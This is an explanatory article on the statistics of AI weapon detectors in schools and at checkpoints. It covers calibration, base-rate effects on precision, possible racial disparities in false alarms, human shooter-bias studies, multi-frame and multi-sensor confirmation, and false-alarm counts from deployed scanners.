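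Another approach is a program that measures how much an image differs from the training data and gives an out-of-distribution warning when the difference is too large. This could alert a school to a camera that has slipped out of focus. It would not help when only the share of threats changes, because each image would still resemble the training data, and it might miss subtle differences between scanners. None of the gun or baggage tests described here measured the effect of such a warning, so it is hard to say how many errors it would prevent.

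### Why a score is not a probability

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of threats. For example, 90% of images with a score of 0.9 should show a threat. Mean average precision does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halved every score from a calibrated detector, its mean average precision would stay the same, but 90% of images with a score of 0.45 would now show a threat.

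Even a well-calibrated score applies only to the conditions in which the developer calibrated it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a threat after seeing a score s are:

odds after = [P(s | threat) / P(s | harmless)] × odds before

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how often threats receive that score divided by how often harmless cases do. Suppose half the images in the developer's test set showed a threat, so the odds of a threat before seeing the score were 1 to 1. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of a threat in that set, the odds after seeing the score were 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio was 9.

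Now suppose the detector moves to a checkpoint where 1% of bags contain a threat, but the images otherwise look the same. The odds of a threat are 1 to 99 before the detector scores a bag, and a score of 0.9 multiplies them by 9, to 9 to 99. That score now means a chance of about 8%. An operator who knows the new base rate can use this calculation to correct the score, but few schools or stations know how many people carry a weapon past their cameras.

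If the images change too, the calculation no longer works because the likelihood ratio changes. Suppose that, on the original cameras, 9% of threats and 1% of harmless cases scored about 0.9. On a dim stairwell camera in the same building, fewer guns and more shadows might score that high, until the share was 3% for both. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 9 to 1, and a score of 0.9 from that camera would provide no information about whether a threat was present.

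A site can recalibrate a detector by checking its scores against labelled local images. Ordinary footage is enough to estimate how harmless scenes score, since nearly all of it is harmless, but threat scores have to come from staged tests on the same cameras. The usual methods then adjust the scores without changing their order, so a detector that scores a clarinet higher than a half-hidden pistol will still do so after recalibration.

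## Whether false alarms fall more often on some people

A detector's false alarm rate is an average over all the harmless people it films or scans, so the rates for particular groups can be very different. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless people overall might flag 4 in 1,000 in a group that makes up a fifth of the crowd, and 1 in 4,000 of everyone else.

This question became a public dispute in Baltimore County because Taki Allen, the Kenwood High School student with the bag of chips, is Black. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education received complaints that the software flagged disadvantaged students and students of colour more than others, The Baltimore Banner reported. The office concluded that the software had shown no bias, but Allen's family rejects that finding.

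### How error rates could become unequal

The training footage may include too few people from some groups. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes research in which detectors built for driving were worse at finding pedestrians with darker skin. The effect of a similar weakness in a gun detector is hard to predict. Omnilert's software, which Baltimore County uses, searches each frame for people and the objects around them. If it missed a person, it would probably also miss the phone in their hand, so that person would trigger fewer false alarms but could also carry a gun undetected. If it found the person but its training footage had shown few phones in dark-skinned hands, it might mistake more phones for guns.

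A classifier can also learn to associate dark skin or hooded jackets with weapons if they appear more often in the weapon pictures than in the harmless ones, just as an early pistol detector learned to rely on white backgrounds. This can happen even if nobody records race, because the images contain visual cues that people commonly associate with particular races. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a very large collection of web images, uses such cues to study race bias.

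Some detectors use a person's posture as well as the appearance of the object. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) describes one that looks for the posture of a person holding a gun. In one example, this prevented a false alarm on a student with a book. But people who hold an arm much as they would with a gun, because of an injury or habit, could trigger more false alarms than others.

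Where detectors are installed can expose some groups to more false alarms, even if the software treats everyone alike. Suppose it wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless passages past a camera. A school where pupils pass the cameras 20,000 times a day will have two false alarms a day, while a school without the software will have none. If most of a county's Black pupils attend the first school, they will bear most of the false alarms. A Center for Law and Social Policy report, cited by the Washington Informer, found that Black and low-income schools receive a disproportionate share of AI surveillance tools, a much broader category than weapons detection. In Baltimore County the software searches all 9,500 or so school cameras, so unequal placement is a less likely explanation for any disparity there.

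The people who check alarms could add their own bias by being quicker to see a weapon in some people's hands than in others'. Psychologists have studied this kind of bias in the laboratory for 25 years.

### Experiments on people

In 2001, the psychologist B. K. Payne published two experiments with what is now the standard weapons identification task. *The Weapons Identification Task* (Rivers, 2017) explains the procedure. A Black or white face appears on a screen for a fifth of a second, followed by a gun or a tool for another fifth. A pattern then covers the picture, and the participant says which object it was. In one version, participants answer as fast as they can without a deadline, and researchers compare response times. In the other, participants have about half a second to answer, and researchers compare errors.

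Payne's participants identified guns faster after seeing Black faces. Under time pressure, they also mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Black faces, as *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat* recounts. The two experiments had only 31 and 32 participants, but many other researchers have since repeated the task. Rivers combined 15 results on response times and 33 on errors. On a correlation scale from 0 to 1, the average effect was 0.33 for response times and 0.45 for errors. He found no sign that journals had published mainly the favourable results, although he warns that such checks cannot rule it out.

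Rivers also ran his own replication with 82 students, using new photographs. The table shows how often they made each mistake.

| Time to answer | Mistake | After a Black face | After a white face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Tool taken for a gun | 46.8% | 38.5% |
| 0.5 seconds | Gun taken for a tool | 25.4% | 32.9% |
| 1 second | Tool taken for a gun | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 1 second | Gun taken for a tool | 14.8% | 15.3% |

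Signal detection theory can separate two possible explanations for the half-second results. Let H be the share of guns that participants called guns and F the share of tools that they called guns, and let z convert a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Then:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well people distinguish guns from tools, and response bias is lower the more readily they answer "gun". Rivers' averages give a sensitivity of about 0.74 after both Black and white faces, but a response bias of about −0.29 after Black faces and −0.08 after white ones. The students could tell the objects apart equally well in both cases but needed less evidence to say "gun" after a Black face. As a result, they made more false alarms after Black faces and missed more guns after white ones.

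With a full second to answer, the students made far fewer mistakes, and the racial gap in false alarms shrank from 8.3 percentage points to 3.4. The deadline's effect on the size of the bias was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054), so the narrowing could be partly due to chance.

Correll, Park and colleagues introduced a different test, the first-person shooter task, in 2002. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* describes the procedure. Participants look at a series of neighbourhood scenes until a man appears holding a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or wallet. They press "Shoot" or "Don't Shoot". With 630 milliseconds to respond, participants tend to shoot more unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. With 850 milliseconds, the bias tends to appear in response times instead of errors. Participants tend to be faster to shoot armed Black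 men than armed white men, and slower to decide against shooting unarmed Black men than unarmed white men.

In 2015, the psychologists Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 studies in which participants decided whether to shoot armed and unarmed targets. Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black* reported that participants were quicker to shoot armed Black targets than armed white ones, slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black targets, and had a lower threshold for shooting Black targets. But Mother Jones' *People Are Quicker to Shoot a Black Target Than a White Target* (2015) reported that overall they shot unarmed Black and white targets at similar rates. The rates of these false alarms did differ in US states with looser gun laws.

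Later studies also found clearer effects for armed targets. *Pulling away from the trigger* reports a large experiment in which participants shot armed Black men more often than armed white men, but showed no racial difference for unarmed men. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* tested about 440 police officers and civilians with Arab and white targets. Participants made fewer errors on armed Arab targets than on armed white ones (by 0.23 standard deviations) and responded to them faster (by 0.34), both fairly small effects. These results suggest that a school reviewer might miss a gun in a white student's hand, in addition to imagining one in a Black student's.

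Guns are also far more common in these experiments than in a school. *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias* varied how often the man on the screen had a gun. As guns became rarer, false alarms generally fell, but the racial difference in how quickly and reliably participants shot armed men generally grew.

The experiments differ from the work of checking alarms. A reviewer can enlarge the picture and study it for several seconds, which should reduce mistakes. But the reviewer also knows that the software has flagged a gun, and the object may be only a blur. Rivers notes that the weapons identification and shooter tasks agree poorly as measures of bias, so neither is a dependable guide to bias in a third task. Measuring bias in alarm reviewers would require testing them on alarm images.

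### Tests of image software

The simplest way to test a machine for this bias is to keep the object the same and change the person holding it. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, did this in April 2020 with Google Vision Cloud, a service that labels pictures. Its article *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that the service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun". After the researchers put a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand, the label changed to "monocular".

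The colour of the hand evidently affected the label, but one picture is not enough to establish an error rate. The overlay also changed the contrast between hand and thermometer, which might have mattered more than skin tone. Google apologised but said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and no evidence of systemic bias. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher who tried several pictures herself, thought the service might be inaccurate without being statistically biased.

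Google responded by showing the "gun" label only when the software was highly certain, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. Raising the threshold this way reduces false alarms for everyone, but if the software gives higher scores to objects in dark-skinned hands, those objects will still make up a disproportionate share of the remaining false alarms.

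Research has found associations between race and weapons in larger models, though not in weapon detectors. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work by Steed and Caliskan, who found that the image-generating model Image GPT associated minority racial groups with weapons. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares models' descriptions of near-identical scenes that differ only in the person's race and gender. One scene is deliberately ambiguous, so the person could be playing baseball or committing violence. For two of the models, miniGPT-4 and instructBLIP, the words most associated with each group included "team", "coach" and "hoodie", but no weapons.

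Several tests from 2026 have stricter designs, but their questions are about the person rather than the object. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a test in which the model sees versions of a real photograph with different faces and must say which person it would feel more comfortable approaching, with instructions to imitate how people in society might judge by appearance. *FairLens* (2026) includes a question about whether security staff would be likely to stop the person at a checkpoint. A model could give biased answers to either question because it has correctly learned that people are biased, so the answers would not show whether it mistakes phones for guns.

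*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) measures where a model directs its attention when asked to find "the criminal" or "the Muslim" in a picture of four people. Nothing in the picture shows who fits either label. Each person appears in all four positions across versions of the picture, and a fair model should give each one 25% of its attention on average. Researchers could adapt the test to weapon detection by giving all four people the same phone and asking the model to find a gun.

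*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) shows why nobody should assume the direction of a bias. It tested eleven language models on written emergency calls, comparing calls that described the suspect as a Black man with otherwise identical calls that did not mention race. Three of the five scenarios, including a stabbing and a street fight in progress, showed no overall effect. When the caller reported a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar, the models treated the English call as slightly more urgent if it described him as Black. In the scenario the researchers considered most racially loaded, seven of the eleven models treated the English call as less urgent if it described the suspect as Black.

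Police video would be closer to the conditions in which weapon detectors work. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested video models on 27 recordings from British officers' body cameras. It reports results separately for noisy, long and edited recordings, so that readers can see failures that would be lost in an average. But the annotators did not label anyone's perceived race, ethnicity, gender or age, so the test cannot give error rates for these groups. Mustafa and Husain also built a system that identifies seized knives from photographs. British police forces already use it, but nobody has measured its accuracy in the field.

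### Whether software that ignores race can be biased

The Maryland inspector general reasoned that Omnilert's software does not use gender or race and analyzes only a moving object, according to The Baltimore Banner. The office attributed the Kenwood alarm to the position and angle of Allen's hand and found that he was holding an item near his hip that stuck out slightly past his fingers. A company spokesperson instead blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

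Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part. He told WMAR-2 News that a white woman walking her dog on school property would not trigger a false alarm, but a Black person doing the same would. He also asked whether the principal would have reported the alarm to police after reviewers had cancelled it if Allen and his teammates had been white. A finding about the software does not answer that question, because it concerns the principal's judgement.

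The inspector general's reasoning does not show that the software is unbiased. A camera image contains skin and clothing along with the object, and a classifier may use any of them. In the thermometer test, Google's software was not given the person's race as an input, yet changing the colour of the hand changed the label. Even a detector that responds only to an object and its outline could make more errors for some people than for others, because the contrast between a hand and a phone depends on the colour of both.

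But the family's evidence is also weak, because one false alarm on a Black student does not show that Black students trigger false alarms more often. Software without a race variable may well have equal false-alarm rates across races.

A ZeroEyes spokesperson went further than the inspector general, telling Undark that there is "no risk of bias based on skin color" because the platform neither recognises faces nor keeps personal or biometric data. Those limits protect students' privacy, but they don't prevent the system from mistaking a student's phone for a gun. The explanation also doesn't account for the company's human reviewers, who can see the person in the picture.

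### Measuring the difference

No vendor, school district or regulator appears to have published false alarm rates by race or skin tone for a weapon detector in use. Calculating these rates requires the number of false alarms and the number of unarmed people screened in each group.

A district can use its alarm log to count the false alarms involving each group, but the log doesn't record how often each group passes the cameras. If Black students appear in 60% of false alarms, the false alarm rates may be equal or very unequal, depending on how often Black students pass the cameras. To find out, a district would have to sample ordinary footage and have people label the perceived race or skin tone of everyone in it. That would create a sensitive record about children, which a school may have good reason not to keep.

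Comparing rare errors between groups also requires a lot of footage. A study would need about 23,500 independent passages from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one and two false alarms per 1,000 passages, at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated recordings of the same few students would not be enough, because they are not independent.

A staged test would be much cheaper. Volunteers with different skin tones and clothes could carry the same phones, umbrellas and clarinets past the same cameras. Because such objects trigger alarms more often, about 290 trials per group would be enough to detect a difference between false-alarm rates of 20% and 30%, provided the trials involved many different people. Including replica guns would also show whether the system missed more weapons in groups with fewer false alarms.

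## Why most alarms are false when threats are rare

Even a detector that treats every group alike and has no software fault will raise mostly false alarms if almost nobody it screens is armed. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless people and correctly flags 95% of armed ones. If it screens a million harmless people and ten armed ones, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones.

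### Deriving precision

Let p be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. If N people enter a building, N × p of them are armed, and the detector raises an alarm for d × N × p of those. The other N × (1 − p) are harmless, and it raises an alarm for f × N × (1 − p) of them. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (d × p) / [d × p + f × (1 − p)]

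Bayes' rule gives the probability that a yes-or-no alarm is real. In an invented example, scanners screen 1,000,000 entries to a group of buildings, and in ten of them the person is carrying a gun. The scanners detect 95% of guns and wrongly flag 1% of harmless entries. On average, they raise an alarm for 9.5 of the ten guns and about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless entries, so roughly 1 alarm in 1,050 is real.

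An alarm still raises the chance that a person is armed from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,050, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 2 million. A guard therefore has a reason to take a second look at someone the scanner flags, but would nearly always be wrong to assume that the person has a gun.

The table shows what happens if engineers improve one number at a time.

| Change | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
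|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.095% (1 in 1,050) |
| Detection rate rises to 100% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.10% (1 in 1,000) |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.94% (1 in 106) |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% (1 in 12) |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.001% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% (1 in 2) |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch only half a gun more on average and would not remove any false alarms. When threats are rare, precision (the share of alarms that are real) is roughly p × d / f, where p is the share of entries with a gun, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Perfect detection would therefore raise precision by a factor of only about 1.05, while f can fall by factors of ten. For half the alarms to be real, the scanners could wrongly flag only about one harmless entry in 105,000.

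But precision alone is a poor basis for choosing a detector. A scanner that found only half the guns but wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless entries would have a precision of nearly 5%, about 50 times that of the original. It would also let five armed people through instead of at most one.

A higher base rate improves precision as much as a lower false alarm rate does. If guards scanned only a tenth of the people entering, and that tenth included everyone carrying the ten guns, precision would rise about tenfold. But if their choice had nothing to do with who was armed, the 100,000 people they scanned would carry one gun on average. Precision would stay the same, and the other nine guns would get in unscanned.

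Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. He found that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits what such software can do. Progress since then has been slow. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) puts the false alarm rate of most learned intrusion detectors at around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000. Gun detectors may do better or worse, but a rate of 1 in 100 produces the 10,000 false alarms in the example.

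The fallacy in Axelsson's title is ignoring the base rate when judging evidence. A school board that hears "only 1% false alarms" may conclude that an alarm is 99% likely to be right. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), which is about finding structural damage in photographs, warns that this mistake is especially common when people evaluate machine-learning systems that detect very rare events.

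A detector's precision falls as it screens more people, unless the number of threats grows too. If the scanners covered ten million entries and the number of guns stayed at ten, only about 1 alarm in 10,500 would be real. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) makes a general version of this argument, in which the chance that a flagged person is a target falls towards zero as the number of people screened grows. The paper treats this decline as inevitable because the volume of data grows exponentially. That may be true of databases that keep expanding, but a single school has a fairly steady number of pupils, so its precision need not keep falling.

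### Two quantities with similar names

In its 2004 report, the National Research Council distinguishes the laboratory false alarm rate from the share of field alarms that prove false. The committee considered the latter share particularly important in practice, because people may stop reacting to alarms if it is very high.

The National Research Council described a hypothetical detector that finds 99% of explosives and clears 99% of harmless cases. Its laboratory false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, stays at 1%, but the share of alarms that are false rises as explosives become rarer. If half the cases contain explosives, as they might in a laboratory test, 1% of the alarms are false. If one case in 100 does, half the alarms are false, and if one in 10,000 does, 99% are. However rare explosives become, the detector still raises an alarm in about 1% of cases.

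The base rate for this calculation has to come from outside the test. The committee suggested that statistics from the FBI or the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives might provide an estimate in some settings. These statistics count only incidents the authorities learned of, so they miss people who carried a device without anyone finding out. An analyst would also need to know how many people passed through the places in question. When threats are rare, a base-rate estimate that is ten times too high makes precision look about ten times higher than it is.

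The false alarm rate can also be higher in the field than in the laboratory, which the National Research Council notes has little background noise. If the scanners in the example wrongly flagged 2% of people at an actual entrance instead of 1%, only about 1 alarm in 2,100 would be real.

Some alarms correctly identify weapons or explosives that pose no threat. The committee gives the example of a munitions delivery passing through a military checkpoint. Similarly, a detector in a school may flag a police officer's holstered pistol. Two sites with identical detectors can report different precision if one counts the officer's pistol as a correct detection and the other counts it as a false alarm.

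People sometimes accept a system even when most of its alarms are false. Most airport metal detector alarms are false when judged as weapon detections, but most passengers accept them because they know that keys and belts set off the machine. The committee doubted that the public would be as patient with explosives detectors.

### Frames instead of people

An entry scanner makes one decision per person, but a video detector makes one for every frame it examines, day and night, so even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a district has 9,500 cameras, about as many as Baltimore County's schools, and the software examines one frame per second from each, or about 821 million frames a day. If it wrongly detects a gun in one frame per 10 million, the district gets about 82 false alarms a day, or 30,000 a year. The sampling rate and error rate are assumptions, not measurements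 of the county's system.

One frame per second is a low assumption. In a press release, Omnilert says its software handles 1 to 30 frames per second, and that an ordinary graphics card can process 55 camera streams at 15 frames per second. The company advertises three to five times as many chances per second to detect a gun as competing products offer, but each is also a chance to mistake something else for a gun. At 15 frames per second, the same error rate would produce about 1,230 false detections a day.

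Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, though, so many of those detections would be the same mistake repeated. If a folded umbrella looks like a rifle in one frame, it probably still does a fifteenth of a second later. Software can merge these repeats into one alarm. Dumitru and Spînu's system, for example, suppresses further alarms for a while if they have the same camera, type of event and subject. The operator gets fewer messages, but the remaining alarm is no more likely to be right.

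Mistakes also cluster by scene. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes software that lets a small drone follow a person, and reports a test on 4,200 frames with nobody in them. At a low threshold, the detector averaged 0.34 false detections per frame. A video of dense, swaying vegetation had 0.65 per frame, while two calmer ones had 0.17 to 0.19. A school district may likewise find that a few cameras cause most of its false alarms. If so, the average error rate from someone else's cameras would be a poor forecast of its own, but the district could move the problem cameras or mask part of their view.

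A small trial can miss the problem. At one error per 10 million frames, a single camera would raise a false alarm about once every 116 days, so a school that tested one for a month would have a 77% chance of seeing none. But 9,500 such cameras would raise 82 false alarms a day.

Repeated frames help detection as well. If a detector recognises a gun in only 30% of frames, and its successes in different frames are independent, it has a 97% chance of recognising the gun at least once in ten frames. Developers can give up part of this advantage to reduce false alarms.

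### Confirmation over several frames

Some video systems reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only if a detection persists over several frames. If a detector wrongly saw a gun in 1% of frames, independently each time, the chance of it being wrong in all five frames of a given run would be 1 in 10 billion. But errors in real video frames are not independent. Olmos and colleagues, who built the MULTICAST system in 2021, distinguish intermittent false detections from persistent ones that stay on a particular object. Requiring a detection to persist removes only the intermittent ones. In their examples, the persistent false detections were of a drinking glass and a mobile phone.

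MULTICAST raises its alarm to the maximum level only when the second detector has confirmed the handgun in five successive frames. If the first detector then loses the gun, the second searches the gun's predicted position for up to five frames before the system drops the alarm. This recovers guns that a hand or blur briefly hides.

The evidence that MULTICAST reduces false alarms is thin. Olmos and colleagues report an 80% reduction, based on five short clips without a gun, filmed on home security cameras. The first detector alone raised an alarm in four of them, and MULTICAST raised none. A system that wrongly raised an alarm in 40% of such clips would still have an 8% chance of raising none in five. The comparison also favoured MULTICAST, because the first detector raised an alarm after a single frame. Applying the five-frame rule to both systems could have shown how much the second detector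 added.

In the five clips that showed a gun, MULTICAST missed one that the first detector had found. The gain was smaller in a separate count of single frames from five YouTube videos. False boxes fell 29%, from 648 to 457, though on one video they rose from 77 to 124. Correct boxes rose from 3,552 to 3,922, partly because rechecking each detection lets the system use lower thresholds.

Dumitru and Spînu's system, published in July 2026, filters possible fires by score, then by whether their size and colour are plausible, and then by whether the detection persists. On single images, the filters without the persistence rule cut the false alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but they also cut the detection rate from 89.7% to 53.6%. On video, with the persistence rule added, the system still caught all but one of the fires. A fire burns for many frames, so the system can miss it in half of them and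 still detect it.

A gun may be in view for only a few seconds. If a detector has an independent 60% chance of recognising the gun in each frame, and the gun is visible for ten frames, a rule requiring five detections in a row would raise an alarm only about 23% of the time. A looser rule, such as any three frames out of ten, would catch more guns but also raise more false alarms. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector also waits for several frames, but they did not test it on video without weapons, so its false alarm rate with this rule is unknown.

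Waiting to confirm a weapon also delays the alarm. In a demonstration clip, their system took 3.2 seconds to confirm one. The student in the Antioch High School shooting fired ten shots within 17 seconds, according to Undark, so a delay that long would last about a fifth of such an attack.

The same researchers' licence-plate reader shows when voting over frames fails. It takes the most common reading across many frames, giving more weight to confident ones, which raised the number of plates read correctly from 22 to 27 out of 33. The software misread the other six in almost every frame, for example by taking a 5 for an S, and a vote cannot correct an error that most frames share. Voting is likely to fail in the same way when a clarinet looks like a rifle from one camera's angle, because it will probably keep looking like one for as long as the pupil holds it that way.

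### A second classifier

In the example of the million entries, suppose everyone the scanners flag goes through a second check with the same error rates, and that its errors are independent of the scanners' errors. The second check keeps about 9 of the 9.5 real alarms and wrongly flags 1% of the 10,000 harmless people, leaving 100 false alarms. Precision rises from about 0.1% to about 8%. The combined detection rate falls slightly, to 90%, because a gun now has to trigger both checks.

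Now suppose the second check repeats half the first one's errors. It flags those 5,000 people again, along with 1% of the other 5,000, for a total of 5,050 false alarms. Precision is only about 0.2%. If c is the share of the first check's errors that the second always repeats, and f₁ and f₂ are the two false alarm rates, then:

combined false alarm rate = f₁ × [c + (1 − c) × f₂]

| Share of errors repeated (c) | False alarms left | Precision |
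|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 199 | 4.3% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 5,050 | 0.2% |

If the second check repeats just 1% of the first check's false alarms, the benefit is halved. The second check cannot remove the false alarms it repeats, however well it handles the remaining cases, and neither can a third check that repeats the same ones.

A developer who multiplies two published error rates assumes that c is zero. It is probably higher in MULTICAST, whose two detectors share their training pictures. To measure c, a developer can collect the first detector's false alarms from ordinary footage and count how many the second also flags. This is one of the cheaper measurements in the field because it requires no weapons.

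The drone software in *Moving Like a Human* has a second stage of this kind, which judges whether a candidate moves as a person does. Tested alone, this stage scored a sequence with a person above one without a person 94% of the time. That figure may overstate how well it works, because the people in that test were computer-rendered and the software could have learned to recognise the rendering. In frames with nobody in them, the stage cut the detector's false detections from 0.338 to 0.165 per frame at a low threshold and from 0.012 to 0.004 at a higher one, so between a third and half of them remained.

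Mandal and colleagues also use a second stage, a vision-language model that examines a stored run of frames in two steps and writes a report instead of only drawing boxes. Such a model could use context that a gun detector lacks, such as a theatre rehearsal. But both work from the same pixels, so both may mistake a blurred phone for a gun. A human reviewer, who also serves as a second check, faces the same limit when the picture is poor.

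### Independent sensors

Sensors that measure different things are less likely to make the same mistake. The National Research Council calls two detection methods completely orthogonal if they detect independent characteristics of an explosive device. One of its examples is a chemical detector for nitrogen-based explosives paired with an infrared imager. Few harmless people would set off both, but even with this pair, false alarms are seldom perfectly independent. An older person is more likely than a student to have both heart tablets, which can set off the chemical detector, and a back brace, which can set off the imager.

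If three independent sensors with the example's error rates all had to agree, about 8.6 of the ten guns and one harmless person would trigger an alarm, for a precision of about 90%. The committee presented very high specificity as a hypothesis and had no field results to support it. It also pointed out that an array of identical sensors might not improve specificity, particularly if a false alarm from any one of them sets off the whole system.

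The result depends on what the system does when the sensors disagree. If both sensors must alarm, the system detects 90% of threats and has a false alarm rate of 0.01%. If either alarm is enough, it detects 99.75%, but the false alarm rate rises to nearly 2% and precision falls to about 1 real threat per 2,000 alarms. A more refined method weights each sensor's output by its reliability. With the example's rates, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a threat by 95 for each alarm and divides them by about 20 for each silent sensor. The committee notes that this weighting is optimal if the sensors' errors are independent, and that dependent sensors need much more complicated methods.

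Setting the weights also requires accurate error rates for each sensor, which are hard to measure for threats that almost never occur. The committee found little research on combining sensors to detect extremely rare events. It suggested letting a system keep learning from its correct and incorrect decisions in use, since tuning it on simulated threats is difficult. But the committee warned that if threats are scarce where the system is used, it may learn to treat everything as harmless.

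Both sensors must also be able to detect the same threat. A camera cannot detect a gun inside a backpack, even when an entry scanner flags it. A school that acted only when both raised an alarm would have very few false alarms but would miss nearly every hidden gun. The National Research Council's advice to combine detectors therefore suits a staffed checkpoint, where two instruments can examine the same person, better than a school with cameras in its corridors and a scanner at its door.

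### Measuring detection with almost no threats

A site can measure its false alarm rate accurately because so many harmless people pass through. If the true rate is 1% and errors are independent, a million entries would produce 10,000 false alarms, give or take about 200. The site can measure its detection rate much less accurately, because the same million entries would include only ten guns.

Suppose a detector has caught every gun in n independent trials. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of such a perfect record would be (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

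m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a detector catches all n guns in a test, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 3/n. For ten guns, this approximation gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%, so the detection rate could be as low as 74%. At a base rate of one gun per 100,000 entries, showing that the detection rate is at least 95% would take about 60 guns without a miss, or six million entries, and showing that it is at least 99% would take 300 guns and 30 million entries. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a detector that caught 59 of 60 guns could still have a miss rate of 8%.

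Most schools have too few real guns appearing on camera to measure a detection rate. A Las Vegas school using ZeroEyes told KTNV that it had had no real activations, which provides no information about how often the system would detect a gun. When a system does miss a gun, staff usually learn of it only if someone fires the gun or finds it by other means.

The same bound shows that most published tests are too small to establish the low false alarm rates needed when threats are rare. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon test included 444 images without a weapon. Even if the detector had flagged none of them, its false alarm rate could still have been as high as 0.7%, or about 7,000 false alarms in a million entries. The same researchers' detector for fights and vandalism raised no false alarms in 50 ordinary clips, but its true rate could still be as high as 6% per clip. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000,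 a developer would need about 300,000 independent harmless cases without a false alarm. Ordinary footage can provide these cases, but thousands of frames of one empty corridor are not independent and amount to little more than one case.

Because few real guns pass the sensor, testers can stage trials in which volunteers carry known replicas or inert devices past it. The testers then know about every miss and can run 60 or 300 trials in days. They can also measure how long each alarm takes, and repeat the test after a software update or a change of cameras. The trials need to vary in conditions that affect detection, such as the volunteer and the door, because 300 walks by one volunteer through one door would reveal little about performance elsewhere in the building.

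The test should also cover the whole system. The National Research Council recommended a measure called system effectiveness, which includes the sensor's error rates, whether the equipment is running, and how much time people have to respond. At Antioch High School, the gun never came into view of a camera running the software. Omnilert told Undark that it has since recommended switching the software on for all eligible cameras where feasible. If a detector recognises 95% of the guns that come into view of a camera running it, but only 60% of guns ever do, the detection rate for the building is 57%. A test conducted only in front of those cameras would give a detection rate of 95%.

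Staged tests cannot show how often real attackers would behave like the volunteers. Testers can only choose weapons, clothes and movements they can imagine, and the committee warned that a detector may find only the threats its designers have thought of. Staged tests also cannot measure precision in use, meaning the share of alarms that are real, because the testers decide how often a weapon appears. A staged test can measure the detection rate for the conditions it covers, but the false alarm rate has to be measured on ordinary days at the same site. To measure precision, staff there must check what set off each alarm. If only one alarm in 1,050 is real, they may have to check thousands to find more than a few guns.

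## What deployed systems have found and missed

Schools, hospitals and police forces that use entry scanners have checked tens of thousands of alarms, and some have released their counts. Most of the public figures are for one product, Evolv Express.

### Counts from entry scanners

Baltimore City's school district, which is separate from Baltimore County's, has Evolv scanners in 27 high schools. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, school officials told a city council committee that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and that roughly 30% set off an alarm, nearly always because of something like a laptop, a can or a drink container. That is about 4,200 alarms a morning, or 750,000 over a 180-day school year. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and, by January 2026, one BB gun in the next.

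Allison Perkins-Cohen, the district's chief of staff, said the scanners seemed to be deterring students from bringing weapons. The counts don't show whether deterrence explains the result, or whether the scanners missed weapons, staff checked bags too quickly, or students rarely brought weapons through these doors in the first place.

Over seven months, Evolv scanners in Dorchester County, Maryland, raised 33,515 alarms in 145,460 scans, according to Cera and Koppelman in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*. Of those alarms, 123 were for weapons, including firearms and knives. Thus 23% of scans set off an alarm, and about 1 alarm in 272 was for a weapon. The article largely defends Evolv, and an investment fund tied to its publisher owned Evolv shares at the time, but the figures came from a public records request and are unfavorable to the product.

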